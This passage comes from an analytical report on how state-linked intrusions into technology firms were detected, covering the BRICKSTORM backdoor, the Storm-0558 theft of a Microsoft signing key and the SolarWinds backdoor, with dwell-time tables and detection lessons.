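In several cases, investigators found BRICKSTORM only in an older backup image because someone had already removed it from the original device. A series of backups can also help date the malware's arrival. If it is in the March copy but not the February one, it probably arrived between the two. This can restore part of the timeline lost with the logs, but it doesn't show what the intruders took.

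Yoder and colleagues recommend that threat hunters start with an inventory of appliances and the network addresses that administrators use to manage them. Analysts can then search firewall logs for traffic from those addresses. An appliance should normally contact the internet from its management address only to download updates or send crash reports to its manufacturer. Connections to any other destination deserve investigation, even if that destination is not on a list of known threats. This method relies on how an appliance should behave, so it can work against malware that nobody has seen before.

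Yoder and colleagues don't say how many victims each method uncovered, or how many learned of the intrusion from an outsider. The distinction between internal and external detection is also less clear than usual, because Google published its search patterns and a free scanning tool along with its account of the campaign. A company that used them and found BRICKSTORM could count as having detected the intruders internally, although it relied on Google's knowledge of earlier victims. Its dwell time would also depend partly on when Google published the tool.

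A clean scan does not prove that a company is safe, because the intruders keep changing their software. CISA first analysed eight samples of the BRICKSTORM backdoor and added three more on December 19, 2025. Two of the new samples were written in a different programming language, and CISA issued a separate search rule for them. The Hacker News has since described a version of BRICKSTORM for another family of operating systems and a newer backdoor developed from it, PLENET.

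### Intruders who came back

A case Volexity published in June 2026 shows how these problems combine. According to The Hacker News, the company discovered the intrusion in September 2025, at least 18 months after the intruders broke in. They had put BRICKSTORM on an Egnyte storage appliance and used it, along with stolen passwords, to reach the victim's Microsoft 365 accounts. Their connections blended in with the victim's normal traffic and bypassed rules on who could log in and from where.

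According to ThreatCluster, a site that collects security news, the investigation began with a suspicious connection from a Linux appliance. This supports the advice to watch what appliances send. It is unclear from this account whether the victim or an outsider spotted the connection, so the case can't count as either internal detection or external notification.

Volexity believes the intruders reached the victim through its managed service provider, an outside company that looks after a client's computers. They had infected the provider's firewall at around the same time as the storage appliance. In CISA's case, the intruders used the password of a service provider's account to reach vCenter. A company may keep excellent logs of its own network and still have no record of what happened on its provider's equipment.

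Software flaws can also remain unfixed long after an intrusion begins. In March 2026, six months after Volexity discovered the intrusion, Egnyte fixed the flaw that the intruders had used on its appliance. In February 2026, Google reported that a suspected Chinese group that also used PLENET had been exploiting a flaw in a Dell recovery product since mid-2024. Customers who installed every available update could still have been vulnerable for more than a year.

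After the first clean-up, the intruders returned to Volexity's client. They used stolen administrator passwords to get into its firewall, connected to other systems from there, and installed more malware on a second storage device. The 18 months covers only the time before the first discovery.

Yoder and colleagues found that the BRICKSTORM intruders typically kept two or more compromised appliances in reserve. At one victim, the intruders installed a new copy of the backdoor after the investigation had begun and set it not to contact its controllers until a date months later. If the company had monitored only its outgoing traffic for the first few weeks after the clean-up, it would have missed that copy.

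## How the State Department's logs exposed Storm-0558

The BRICKSTORM intruders hid on machines belonging to their victims or the victims' suppliers. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, another group with ties to the Chinese government, read email at 22 organisations without breaking into any machine the victims owned. It used a secret key belonging to Microsoft, which hosted the mailboxes, to forge the sign-in tokens that let users in.

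The US State Department noticed the intrusion, and Microsoft learned of it, and that someone had its key, only by following up the department's report. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private security specialists, questioned 20 organisations, including Microsoft.

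Microsoft (2023) called the group Storm-0558 in its technical analysis and renamed it Antique Typhoon in August 2024. Security researchers have followed the group for more than 20 years, and the industry links it to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and other companies.

### What a signing key does

A webmail user types a password once, when signing in. The provider's identity system then issues a token, a small piece of data that identifies the user's account. The browser sends the token with each later request, and the mail server opens the mailbox without requiring the password again.

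A digital signature protects the token against forgery. The identity system computes the signature from the token's contents and a secret number called the signing key. The mail server checks the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't produce one. If someone changes the account name in a token, the signature no longer matches and the server rejects the token.

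A thief who copies the signing key can use his own computer to forge a valid token for any account the key covers. He does not need the user's password or the code that many services send to a phone as a second check, because the token indicates that the user has already signed in. The owner still has the original key, so nothing is missing.

### An old key that opened the wrong mailboxes

Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as personal Hotmail addresses. Companies and government departments had accounts in a separate system with its own keys. A consumer key should therefore not have opened State Department accounts, and by 2023 this one should no longer have worked for any account.

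Providers regularly replace, or rotate, their signing keys so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft rotated its enterprise keys automatically but its consumer keys manually and infrequently. It planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but postponed this. Later that year, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, it stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert for keys in use that were too old.

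A separate mistake let the consumer key open enterprise mail. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company introduced a shared list of its consumer and enterprise public keys in September 2018 for applications that handled both kinds of account. Programs using the list needed to check that a signature was genuine and that the key was allowed to sign for that kind of account. Microsoft's software libraries checked only the signature, but the mail system's developers assumed the libraries did both when they adopted the list in 2022.

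If the intruders had the key before 2022, it became far more useful while they held it, because the flaw in enterprise mail did not exist when they took it. Microsoft doesn't know when they discovered the flaw but suspects they found it by trial and error.

The key and the flaw together gave the intruders access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service for organisations, but they used that access sparingly. Microsoft (2023) first estimated that about 25 organisations were affected, and the Board's final count was 22, along with 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China and Congressman Don Bacon. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

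Microsoft believes that the intruders weighed what they wanted to learn against the chance of detection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Steals Microsoft Signing Key, Spies on US Government* reports that Shir Tamari of the cloud security company Wiz argued the key could have opened Microsoft's file storage and its Teams messaging service as well as email. Microsoft told the Board that its logs showed the intruders using the key only against email.

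### The paid log and the "Big Yellow Taxi" rule

Exchange Online can record access to mailboxes in a log called MailItemsAccessed. In early 2023, Microsoft supplied this log only to customers who paid for premium auditing, which government agencies could get through a licence called G5. The State Department had bought that licence, but few, if any, of the other victims had.

The log is hard to use because it records every legitimate access to mail, and users and their programs open mail all day. The department's analysts drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. They listed all the applications that normally opened the department's mail and wrote custom rules, including one called "Big Yellow Taxi", to raise an alert when access departed from the usual pattern. The Board heard that few organisations analysed the log in such detail and that smaller ones would find it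 difficult.

A forged token can pass a log-in check because its account name and signature are both valid. But the intruders still had to use an application to open the messages, and the log recorded which application accessed which mailbox. CISA later advised other agencies to search their logs for unexpected access by applications with irregular identifiers. It also ran a test imitating the intruders' method of extracting mail and concluded that they could not have avoided creating entries in MailItemsAccessed.

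On June 15, 2023, the State Department's security staff detected anomalies in access to its mail. The next day, a Friday, an analyst saw several alerts from a rule called Big Yellow Taxi. The activity could have passed for normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The department rated the event as moderate but investigated it anyway, and contacted Microsoft the same day.

By June 19, the department knew that intruders had accessed six accounts. Some belonged to staff supporting the Secretary of State's upcoming trip to Beijing, which helped investigators understand what the intruders were after. The department later identified seven more accounts, one of them from a copy of a rented server the intruders had used.

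To catch the intruders, the department needed both the log it had bought and staff who knew what its ordinary mail traffic looked like. Those staff also had to be willing to follow up a type of alert that had been a false alarm before. CISA staff were already hunting for threats on the department's systems at its request, but the Board credits the department's own analysts with the discovery.

### Ten days to the forged tokens

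Microsoft first considered the usual explanations, an infected device or a stolen password. It did not discover until June 26 that the intruders were using tokens its identity system had never issued. Someone outside the company was signing them with the 2016 key, and enterprise mailboxes were accepting them. Microsoft investigated through the night and on June 27 gave the incident its highest urgency rating.

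The delay also slowed other investigators. Because of Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suspected that the intruders were stealing tokens from people's devices, particularly iPhones and iPads. It spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as possible, but the devices had no part in the intrusion.

Exactly when the intruders lost access is unclear. The Board says Microsoft canceled the key on June 24, two days before the company discovered that the key had been misused, and doesn't explain why the cancellation came first. By June 27, Microsoft had also cleared stored data from other systems so that existing forged tokens would stop working. The intruders soon tried to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing, or sending deceptive messages to obtain passwords or other access.

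Once Microsoft recognised the key, investigators could find the other victims much more easily by searching for tokens signed with it. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with the 2016 key, so every new token with that signature had to come from the intruders. Investigators also obtained the program the intruders used to sign tokens, which helped them search Microsoft's logs for more activity.

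Microsoft could in principle have run a similar check before June 2023, because the key was already supposed to have stopped signing new tokens. The Board concluded that the company could probably have stopped or detected the intrusion itself if it had looked for tokens that did not match the way it generated its own.

### Victims who could not look back

The State Department detected the intrusion internally, but most of the other victims learned of it from Microsoft, because only Microsoft could identify them. When Microsoft identified victims without the licence for enhanced logging, it switched the logging on for them, but the new records covered only what happened from then on. Microsoft could not give these customers earlier records because it had not collected any.

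Microsoft told the Commerce Department on June 23 that it had been breached, a week after the State Department had raised the alarm. Microsoft first dated the intruders' access to Commerce data, and their theft of it, to June 21, but audit logs it supplied later showed access on June 6. This lengthened the known dwell time at Commerce from 2 days to 17. The intruders were therefore in Commerce's mail nine days before the State Department noticed anything.

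Commerce asked for the internal records that Microsoft had used to trace the intruders, so it could judge the damage itself. Microsoft shared parts of the department's audit logs and a list of internet addresses to search for. The Board found that this incomplete data limited Commerce's assessment. Similarly, the British agency could not verify Microsoft's claims about earlier activity at the British victims because it lacked the enhanced logs.

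If Commerce had had the premium log but never studied the entries, it would still have missed the break-in on June 6. But on June 23 it could have used them to see which mailboxes the intruders had accessed.

### Warnings that looked like spam

Microsoft began notifying organisations around June 19 and individuals around July 4. It sent text messages, emails to recovery addresses and pop-up messages through an authenticator app. Some recipients told the FBI that they had taken the warnings for spam and ignored them.

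Congressman Bacon received an email asking him to change his password, thought it looked strange, and changed the password without using the link. A month later, the FBI told him that intruders had got into his personal email through a compromise at Microsoft. A new password would not have kept out intruders with forged tokens, but Microsoft had disabled the key used to forge them before it began writing to individuals.

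Legal limits also slowed the effort to identify victims. Microsoft could not at first tell government agencies which of their employees' personal email accounts had been breached, and it suggested that the government obtain a warrant for the names. On July 10, it lawfully gave the FBI a list of affected accounts. By July 25, almost six weeks after the State Department's call, the FBI had identified nearly all the owners. Because some victims had ignored Microsoft's messages, the FBI decided to notify every identified owner through government channels.

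A victim may not learn of an intrusion on the day an outside party sends the notification. The Board recommended that phones' operating systems display a distinctive warning, modelled on the "amber alerts" that American authorities send to phones when a child is missing. It also wanted cloud companies to confirm that victims in the most serious cases had received their warnings.

### Two clocks

The intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, from May 15 until late June. The State Department discovered the intrusion on June 15, which makes the dwell time 31 days. Neither figure includes the time the intruders held the key before using it.

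| What the intruders had | Earliest known date | Discovery | Known dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department mailboxes | June 13, 2023 | June 15, 2023 | 2 days |
| Commerce Department mailboxes | June 6, 2023 | June 23, 2023 | 17 days |
| Mailboxes at any victim | May 15, 2023 | June 15, 2023 | 31 days |
| The signing key | Unknown | June 26, 2023 | Unknown |

The June 13 date comes from what the State Department told the FBI on June 21, while it was still investigating. The May 15 date is also uncertain. The Board heard that access may have begun earlier, because Microsoft had based the date on logs that it normally kept for 30 days. May 15 is 32 days before the State Department's call, about as far back as those logs would go. But Microsoft told the Board that the first malicious activity in its May logs came days after the intruders had set up the servers for the operation, which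 suggests that the logs may include the start of the intrusion.

The intruders could have stolen the key at any time between its creation in 2016 and their first use of it, which Microsoft dates to May 2023. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including that an insider took the key when the company created it and that the intruders had a quantum computer able to break the encryption. For each one, it told its teams to establish how the theft had happened, whether the same method would still work, and whether Microsoft would now detect it. When the Board finished its review nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still could not say how or when the key had left its systems.

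### The crash-dump explanation

In September 2023, Microsoft thought Storm-0558 had probably taken the signing key from a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when it crashes. A system that signed consumer tokens had crashed in April 2021. According to Microsoft, a software fault had left the key in the dump, and the company's scanning tools had not detected it. Staff had then moved the file from an isolated network to an internet-connected one where they examined faults. Storm-0558 had later taken over the account of an engineer with access to that network.

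Microsoft said the intruders had most probably taken the key from a crash dump, but that its log retention policies had left it without specific evidence of the theft. It then realised that it had not found a crash dump containing the key, and it had no logs that could support the theory or rule it out.

Microsoft admitted the error to the Board in November 2023 and corrected its public account on March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. It had earlier described the error as "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found the cause would assume it had closed the route the intruders had used.

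The evidence for the intrusion into the engineer's account is stronger. Microsoft bought a networking company, Affirmed Networks, in 2020, and believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer access to its corporate network, and the intruders used this access between April and August 2021 to look for documents about how Microsoft managed its cloud service and identified its users.

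Microsoft links the 2021 intrusion to the stolen key mainly because it is the only other known case of Storm-0558 in its network. If the intruders took the key then, they held it for about two years before anyone found out. But Microsoft would have reached the same conclusion if they had stolen the key during an intrusion it never noticed, so this reasoning can't settle the date. In its 2024 correction, Microsoft kept an operational error and the engineer's compromised account as its leading hypothesis.

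### A theft that only its use revealed

The State Department noticed strange access to its email. Microsoft traced the access to forged tokens, and the signatures on the tokens led investigators to the stolen key. They would not have had this evidence if the intruders had never used the key, because no alert or log at Microsoft led them to the theft.

The intruders might also have escaped notice if they had left the State Department alone, because most or all of their other targets lacked the paid log. Microsoft might still have discovered the theft, since continued use would have given it and its customers more chances. But on the evidence the Board gathered, the discovery depended on the intruders using the key against a customer that kept detailed records and studied them.

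Unlike stolen model weights, which a thief can run on his own machines, a stolen signing key is useful only when the thief contacts its owner's systems. The intruders could sign a token in private, but they had to send it to Microsoft to read a mailbox. Some other cloud companies took advantage of this. Google, for instance, had redesigned its identity system to rely as far as possible on credentials that it records in a database when it issues them. A forged credential has no entry there, so Google can reject it even if the signature is correct. This method reveals a theft only when the thief first tries to use the key.

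To detect the copying of a key, a company needs records of who has accessed it. The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys, analyse the logs continuously, and keep them for as long as the key is in use and at least two years after it expires. For the 2016 key, which still worked in June 2023, that would have meant keeping every record from 2016 until at least 2025. Such logs might have shown when the thieves copied the key, if they did so through a system that logged access.

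The Board also noted that the intruders may have accessed other keys and sensitive data. Microsoft reported no sign that they had used any other consumer key, but this is weak evidence that they took no others, because the theft of the first was discovered only through its use. Microsoft replaced its other signing keys after the intrusion, so any stolen copies of those would have become useless.

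### What Microsoft changed

Lawmakers criticised Microsoft for charging customers extra for security logs, and in July 2023 the company agreed to offer enhanced logging for free, according to CIO Dive, a trade news site. The Board wanted every cloud company to keep records of all access to customers' business data for at least six months, by default and for free. Victims in Commerce's position could then look back well beyond the few weeks that mattered in 2023, but someone would still have to search the records to find an intruder.

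In November 2023, Microsoft began a wider programme of security reforms, the Secure Future Initiative. By April 2025, it had moved all its consumer and enterprise token-signing keys into stronger storage with automatic rotation, SecurityWeek reports. Some are in hardware security modules, devices built to hold keys and sign with them internally. Others are in confidential virtual machines, which protect data from the rest of the computer while a program is using it. At that point, Microsoft said that 5 of the programme's 28 objectives were nearly complete and that it had made significant progress on another 11.

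Microsoft's signing systems took longer to move than the keys. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025) reports that Microsoft had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines and was still moving the enterprise one. In a later progress summary that refers to its November 2025 report, Microsoft said the enterprise migration was about 95% complete. These changes should make a key harder to copy and shorten the time a stolen one works, but they can't recover the missing evidence about the 2016 key.

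No newer finding has explained that theft. In April 2025, The Hacker News quoted Microsoft's security chief, Charlie Bell, still referring to the methods "that we suspect the actor used". As of June 2026, Microsoft's latest correction to its account of the theft was the one from March 2024. The Board, which had pressed for that correction, is unlikely to resolve the question, because the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, according to a news report cited in the encyclopedia entry *Cyber Safety Review Board*.

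## How FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor

In late November 2020, FireEye, the US security company that then owned Mandiant, found intruders in its own network. It traced how they had got in and discovered a backdoor in Orion, a program that thousands of companies and government agencies used to monitor their networks. The intruders had hidden the backdoor in official updates from Orion's maker, SolarWinds.

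The security news site Krebs on Security (2020) reports that SolarWinds told regulators it had about 33,000 Orion customers, fewer than 18,000 of whom might have installed a version with the backdoor. According to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, the US and British governments attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021. Russia has denied involvement.

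Before FireEye found the backdoor, at least three other organisations had come across the same campaign in 2020, and none of them recognised it.

### A backdoor in a genuine update

The intruders tampered with SolarWinds' build system, which turns source code into the program customers install, so that it added the backdoor to Orion. They didn't change the source code itself, so a programmer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then digitally signed the finished file, and customers who checked the signature correctly confirmed that the update came from SolarWinds.

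FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) names the backdoor SUNBURST and describes how it avoided notice. It lay dormant for about two weeks after the update. It then contacted a domain the intruders controlled, disguising its traffic as the messages Orion normally sends to SolarWinds. It did not run when certain analysis tools were running, and it disabled some security services.

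The intruders learned from the backdoor's first contacts which organisations they had reached, and they pursued only a few. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing in February 2021 that Microsoft knew of about 60 such victims and the government of about 100, which is less than 1% of the organisations that had installed the backdoor (transcript published as *Open Hearing*, 2022).

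The intruders first stole these victims' passwords and other credentials so they could log in as employees, then targeted email and documents. FireEye found that they routinely removed the backdoor once they could log in that way.

### From first access to disclosure

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | Earliest reported access to SolarWinds' systems |
| October 2019 | Intruders add harmless code to Orion as a trial |
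| March 24, 2020 | SolarWinds unknowingly signs a file containing the backdoor |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases updates with the backdoor |
| May 2020 | A government agency warns SolarWinds about Orion |
| June and July 2020 | Intruders use Orion to enter a US think tank |
| October 5, 2020 | Palo Alto Networks blocks an attack through its Orion server and tells SolarWinds |
| Late November 2020 | FireEye finds intruders in its network |
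| December 8, 2020 | FireEye announces its own breach |
| December 12, 2020 | FireEye tells SolarWinds about the backdoor |
| December 13, 2020 | FireEye publishes its findings |

The January 2019 date comes from the law firm Holland & Knight's (2024) summary of a court case against SolarWinds, brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates publicly traded companies. According to Haynes Boone's *Judge Curtails SEC’s Cybersecurity Claims Against SolarWinds, Setting Precedent for Future Cases*, the SEC said the intruders entered through SolarWinds' VPN and collected employees' passwords. Unit 42 traced the campaign's internet domains back to August 2019 but could not say when or how the intruders had first reached the build system.

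SolarWinds' dwell time, from January 2019 to December 12, 2020, was 681 to 711 days, depending on the start date in January. For customers, the count can't start before March 24, 2020, when SolarWinds signed the file. A customer who installed it that day had had the backdoor for 264 days at disclosure, and one who installed an update on June 30 had had it for 166.

For most customers, these figures measure how long the backdoor was on their machines, because no intruder used it to get in. Even on the machines of customers the intruders targeted, the backdoor was inactive for about the first two weeks, so they could have used it for at most roughly 250 days.

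How long the intruders were inside FireEye's own network is less certain. Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network* takes its estimate from Mandia's testimony. He said the intruders came in through Orion, so they can't have been there for more than about eight months. They were also inactive for most of that time, which gave a security team few chances to detect them while they were active. In Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*, Mandia describes them as working for three hours one day, staying away for a week, and returning for another couple of hours.

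### The second phone

FireEye's employees logged in remotely with a password and a code sent to their phone. The discovery began with an alert that one employee's account had registered a second phone to receive the codes, according to Mandia's testimony to a House hearing (*Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, 2021).

Such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out, so FireEye's staff could easily have dismissed this one. They followed it up and found that the employee had not registered a new device and that someone else was using the account.

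This step required an alert for new phones and someone willing to check it, but no special skill. The alert was unrelated to Orion. Like the State Department with Storm-0558, FireEye noticed what the intruders did with their access before it knew how they had obtained it.

Finding the backdoor took far more work. FireEye put about 100 people on the investigation and already had tools that recorded what the intruders did. The investigators soon saw signs of a foreign intelligence service. They also found that the intruders had taken the programs FireEye's red teams use to test customers' defences. Krebs on Security reported that about 300 programs were taken.

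FireEye announced the theft on December 8 and released more than 500 countermeasures that other organisations could use to detect or block the stolen tools. Mandia said in February 2021 that he had seen no evidence of anyone using the stolen tools. The countermeasures made the tools harder to use, so in this case even a late discovery reduced their value to the intruders.

FireEye still did not know how the intruders had got in. The earliest trace was on a server that ran Orion, and the investigators turned to it after exhausting their other leads. The Orion update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable. FireEye didn't have SolarWinds' source code, so it had to work backwards from the finished program and read through more than a million lines of machine instructions. Mandia told the senators that this was "the last place you'd look for an intrusion".

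FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor on December 12, two or three weeks after the alert and four days after announcing its own breach. The campaign therefore counts as an internal detection at FireEye and an external notification at SolarWinds. Mandia said that most of the other victims also had no idea of the intrusion until the police or a business partner, such as FireEye or Microsoft, told them.

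After FireEye published its findings on December 13, other organisations could search for the backdoor. Two days later, according to Unit 42, Microsoft and other companies took over the domain that the backdoor contacted and used it to shut the backdoor down. The shutdown did not remove intruders who already had employees' passwords. CISA also found evidence of the same group's methods at organisations with no sign of a compromised Orion server, so FireEye's discovery exposed only some of the ways the group got in.

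### Three earlier sightings

Volexity had already dealt with the same intruders three times at one client, a US think tank. The first time, they had gone unnoticed for several years, according to SecurityWeek's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails*. After Volexity removed them, they came back through a flaw in the think tank's mail server. They got in a third time, through Orion, in June and July 2020.

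Volexity's investigators concluded that the intruders had probably got in through the Orion server, but could not tell whether they had used an unknown flaw in Orion or some other means. Volexity suspected the server about five months before FireEye did, but SolarWinds, which made Orion, never learned of the suspicion. In a statement that SecurityWeek quotes, Volexity said it "was not in a position to report the circumstances surrounding the breach to SolarWinds".

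The evidence on the Justice Department's sighting is less clear. Techzine's *Department of Justice already knew of SolarWinds hack in May 2020* relays a report by *Wired*, based on its sources, that the department noticed suspicious traffic that May, before it had signed a contract with SolarWinds. Despite its headline, the article says that the department seemed unaware of what the traffic meant. The department had earlier claimed that it learned of the hack on December 24.

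The record of the SEC's case against SolarWinds supports the central claim. Holland & Knight reports that the US Trustee Program, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases, told SolarWinds in 2020 about suspicious activity linked to Orion. ProgramBusiness' *SEC Sues SolarWinds Over 2020 Hack Attributed to Russians*, a reposted news report, dates a government agency's warning to May. These accounts probably describe the same incident. SolarWinds failed to find the cause of the activity.

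Dwell time runs until someone recognises the intrusion. In May, SolarWinds didn't know that the warning pointed to an intrusion in its own systems, so its dwell time is about 23 months. It would be about 16 months if the May warning counted as the discovery.

The autumn sighting is the best documented, because Palo Alto Networks published an account through Unit 42. On September 29, 2020, one of its Orion servers contacted the intruders' domain. On October 5, the server downloaded a second malicious program, but the company's security software stopped it from running. Security staff disconnected the server, investigated, and told SolarWinds. They concluded that the attack had failed and that the company had lost no data.

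Palo Alto Networks thought this was an isolated incident. It recognised the attack as part of a campaign only after the disclosure on December 13, 69 days after it had blocked the program.

### Why the pieces stayed apart

Each organisation had seen the backdoor's effects on its own network, and each effect had more likely explanations than a corrupted update from a reputable supplier. A server that contacts an unfamiliar domain, for example, may have an ordinary infection, which the owner can deal with by disconnecting the server and checking nearby machines. Someone with reports from all three unrelated organisations could have suspected a common cause much more easily, but nobody had all three.

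SolarWinds received two reports about Orion servers, one from the US Trustee Program and one from Palo Alto Networks. Volexity did not contact SolarWinds because it did not know how the intruders were getting in, but a third report might have helped SolarWinds work that out. An investigator who waits for a full explanation before contacting the supplier may be withholding evidence the supplier needs to find that explanation.

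The intruders also made it hard to link one victim to another. They often used separate servers for each victim and gave those servers names copied from the victim's network. They usually connected from addresses in the victim's country, so, as with BRICKSTORM, the names and addresses found at one victim would often have matched nothing at another. The dormant period separated the update from the first suspicious traffic, so an administrator who checked what had changed on the day the traffic began would not have seen the update.

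The backdoor contacted the same domain at every victim, which was one clue that connected them. After the disclosure, Unit 42 searched Palo Alto Networks' logs of domain look-ups to see when organisations had installed the update. It found requests from April to November 2020, with a peak in July. The same search in October would have found about six months of requests, which would have suggested that the incident was not isolated. It would not have proved that the requests were malicious, and the investigators had less reason to search widely once they had stopped the attack.

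Mandia told the House hearing that companies fear lawsuits, falling share prices and bad publicity if they report an intrusion. He proposed a confidential reporting system modelled on the one that lets airline staff report safety problems without punishment. At the Senate hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained that information about attacks too often sits in separate "silos" in government and industry. These obstacles don't explain what happened with the two warnings that did reach SolarWinds.

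### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

A trial might have shown what SolarWinds could have learned from those warnings. In October 2023, the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors. According to Holland & Knight (2023), the SEC alleged that SolarWinds learned in mid-2020 of attacks on customers that it might have been able to trace to Orion.

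The judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds on July 18, 2024. *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (Prager and Sarlitto, 2024) reports that he rejected the claim that the company's disclosure controls had failed. These controls are the procedures for getting important information to the people who decide what to tell investors. He let the SEC continue only with claims about a description of its security practices that SolarWinds had put on its website in 2017.

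On November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped these too, and it cannot bring them again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision only as an exercise of the agency's discretion. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the parties' agreement does not address what may have changed.

The SEC's account of the warnings was therefore never tested at trial. The 2024 ruling concerned whether the alleged conduct would break securities law, not whether better investigators could have found the backdoor in May. Neither the outcome of the case nor the SEC's allegations show whether SolarWinds handled the warnings well.

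### A skilled customer or an intruder's mistake

The case can be read as encouraging, because an intruder who attacks many organisations through one supplier has to escape notice at all of them, and the most capable organisations can warn the rest. If each of about 100 chosen victims had an independent 1% chance of uncovering the backdoor by December 2020, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would do so. With a 5% chance each, it would be almost certain that at least one would, but with 0.1% each, the chance would be only about 10%.

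Nobody knows the real figure, and it must have varied between victims. FireEye was surely far more likely to find the backdoor than the think tank was. But Volexity and Palo Alto Networks, which both investigate intrusions professionally, had each already dealt with a compromised Orion server without finding what was wrong with the software. The calculation is also no reassurance for a company that is an intruder's only target, because no other victim can warn it.

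The other reading is that the discovery depended on the intruders making a mistake inside a security company. At FireEye, they registered a phone, which set off an alert. They had used a quieter way past the phone code at the think tank, where they stole a secret key and used it to make the mail server treat a user as having already passed the check. The system that sent the codes logged no login attempt.

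Calling the phone registration a mistake may be too harsh. Registering a phone is a sensible way to keep access to a company that ignores alerts about new phones, and the intruders may not have had the key needed for the quieter method at FireEye. Breaking into FireEye at all was the greater risk, although the company had tools worth stealing.

Mandia is the main source for how hard the backdoor was to find. As the head of a security company that the intruders had breached, he had an interest in calling them exceptional, but the other cases support his account. Palo Alto Networks, a competitor with no reason to flatter FireEye, admitted that it had misjudged its own incident.

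The senators wondered what would have happened without FireEye, and Marco Rubio, the committee's vice chairman, thought the operation might have continued "to this day". Three partial sightings between May and October suggest that more would have followed, and one of those later ones might have led to the backdoor. But the look-ups that Unit 42 counted fell after July, and the intruders were removing the backdoor wherever they no longer needed it, so there was less to find each month.

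On balance, the evidence fits the second reading better. Finding the backdoor took someone who checked a routine alert, and then an organisation with both the ability and a reason to take another company's software apart. Palo Alto Networks probably had the ability, but it had blocked the attack and believed it had lost nothing. FireEye kept looking because its tools had been stolen and it could not explain how the thieves had got in.

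## Who noticed first in other technology-firm intrusions

FireEye found the SolarWinds intruders in its own network, while SolarWinds and most of the other victims learned of them from others. In other state intrusions into technology firms, some victims also detected the intruders themselves and some were told. The table lists eleven discoveries in date order. The dates come from company statements, filings and official reports where these exist, but the start dates for NXP and F5 come from press reports.

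| Victim | First known access | Discovery | Interval | Who noticed first | What gave the intruder away | Had data left? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Operation Aurora) | Not published | Mid-December 2009 | Unknown | Google | Odd activity, few details published | Yes |
| RSA | Not published | March 2011 | Unknown | RSA | Activity that its own security systems picked up | Yes |
| NXP | Late 2017 | January 2020 | Just over two years | Fox-IT, while investigating a breach at an airline | Connections between the airline and NXP | Yes |
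| SolarWinds | January 2019 | December 12, 2020 | 681 to 711 days | FireEye, a customer | A second phone on a FireEye employee's account | Yes, from customers |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise (files) | May 2023 | June 2023 | Two months at most | Whoever notified the company | Not published | Yes |
| Microsoft (Storm-0558) | May 15, 2023 | June 15, 2023 | 31 days | The US State Department, a customer | Unusual access to mailboxes | Yes |
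| Cloudflare | November 14, 2023 | November 23, 2023 | 9 days | Cloudflare | A change to a group of administrators | Cloudflare assumed so |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise (email) | May 2023 | December 12, 2023 | 195 to 225 days | Whoever notified the company | Not published | Yes |
| Microsoft (Midnight Blizzard) | Late November 2023 | January 12, 2024 | About seven weeks | Microsoft | Records of programs reading email | Yes |
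| F5 | Late 2023 | August 9, 2025 | 19 to 22 months | Not published | Not published | Yes |
| Targets of GTG-1002 | Not published | Mid-September 2025 | Unknown | Anthropic, the attackers' AI supplier | Suspicious use of its model, Claude | Yes, from some targets |

The victim noticed first in four of the eleven cases, and someone else did in six. The remaining case, F5, could belong in either group. In all eleven, the intruders had taken data before anyone discovered them, or the company assumed they had.

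The column on what gave the intruder away is the most relevant to theft. In the cases where the trigger is known, it was never a large transfer of data out of the network. At Microsoft and the State Department, investigators noticed programs reading email. In other cases, the clue was a new phone, a change to an account's permissions, or a connection to another victim.

### Cloudflare's alert on day nine

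Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, has published an unusually exact account of how it detected intruders itself. In *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas give the times of many of the steps to the minute. They believe the intruders worked for a government but don't name one.

The intrusion into Cloudflare began in October 2023, when intruders broke into its supplier Okta, which manages log-ins for businesses, and obtained thousands of credentials for Cloudflare's systems. Cloudflare meant to replace them all, but missed one access token and three accounts because it wrongly believed that nobody used them.

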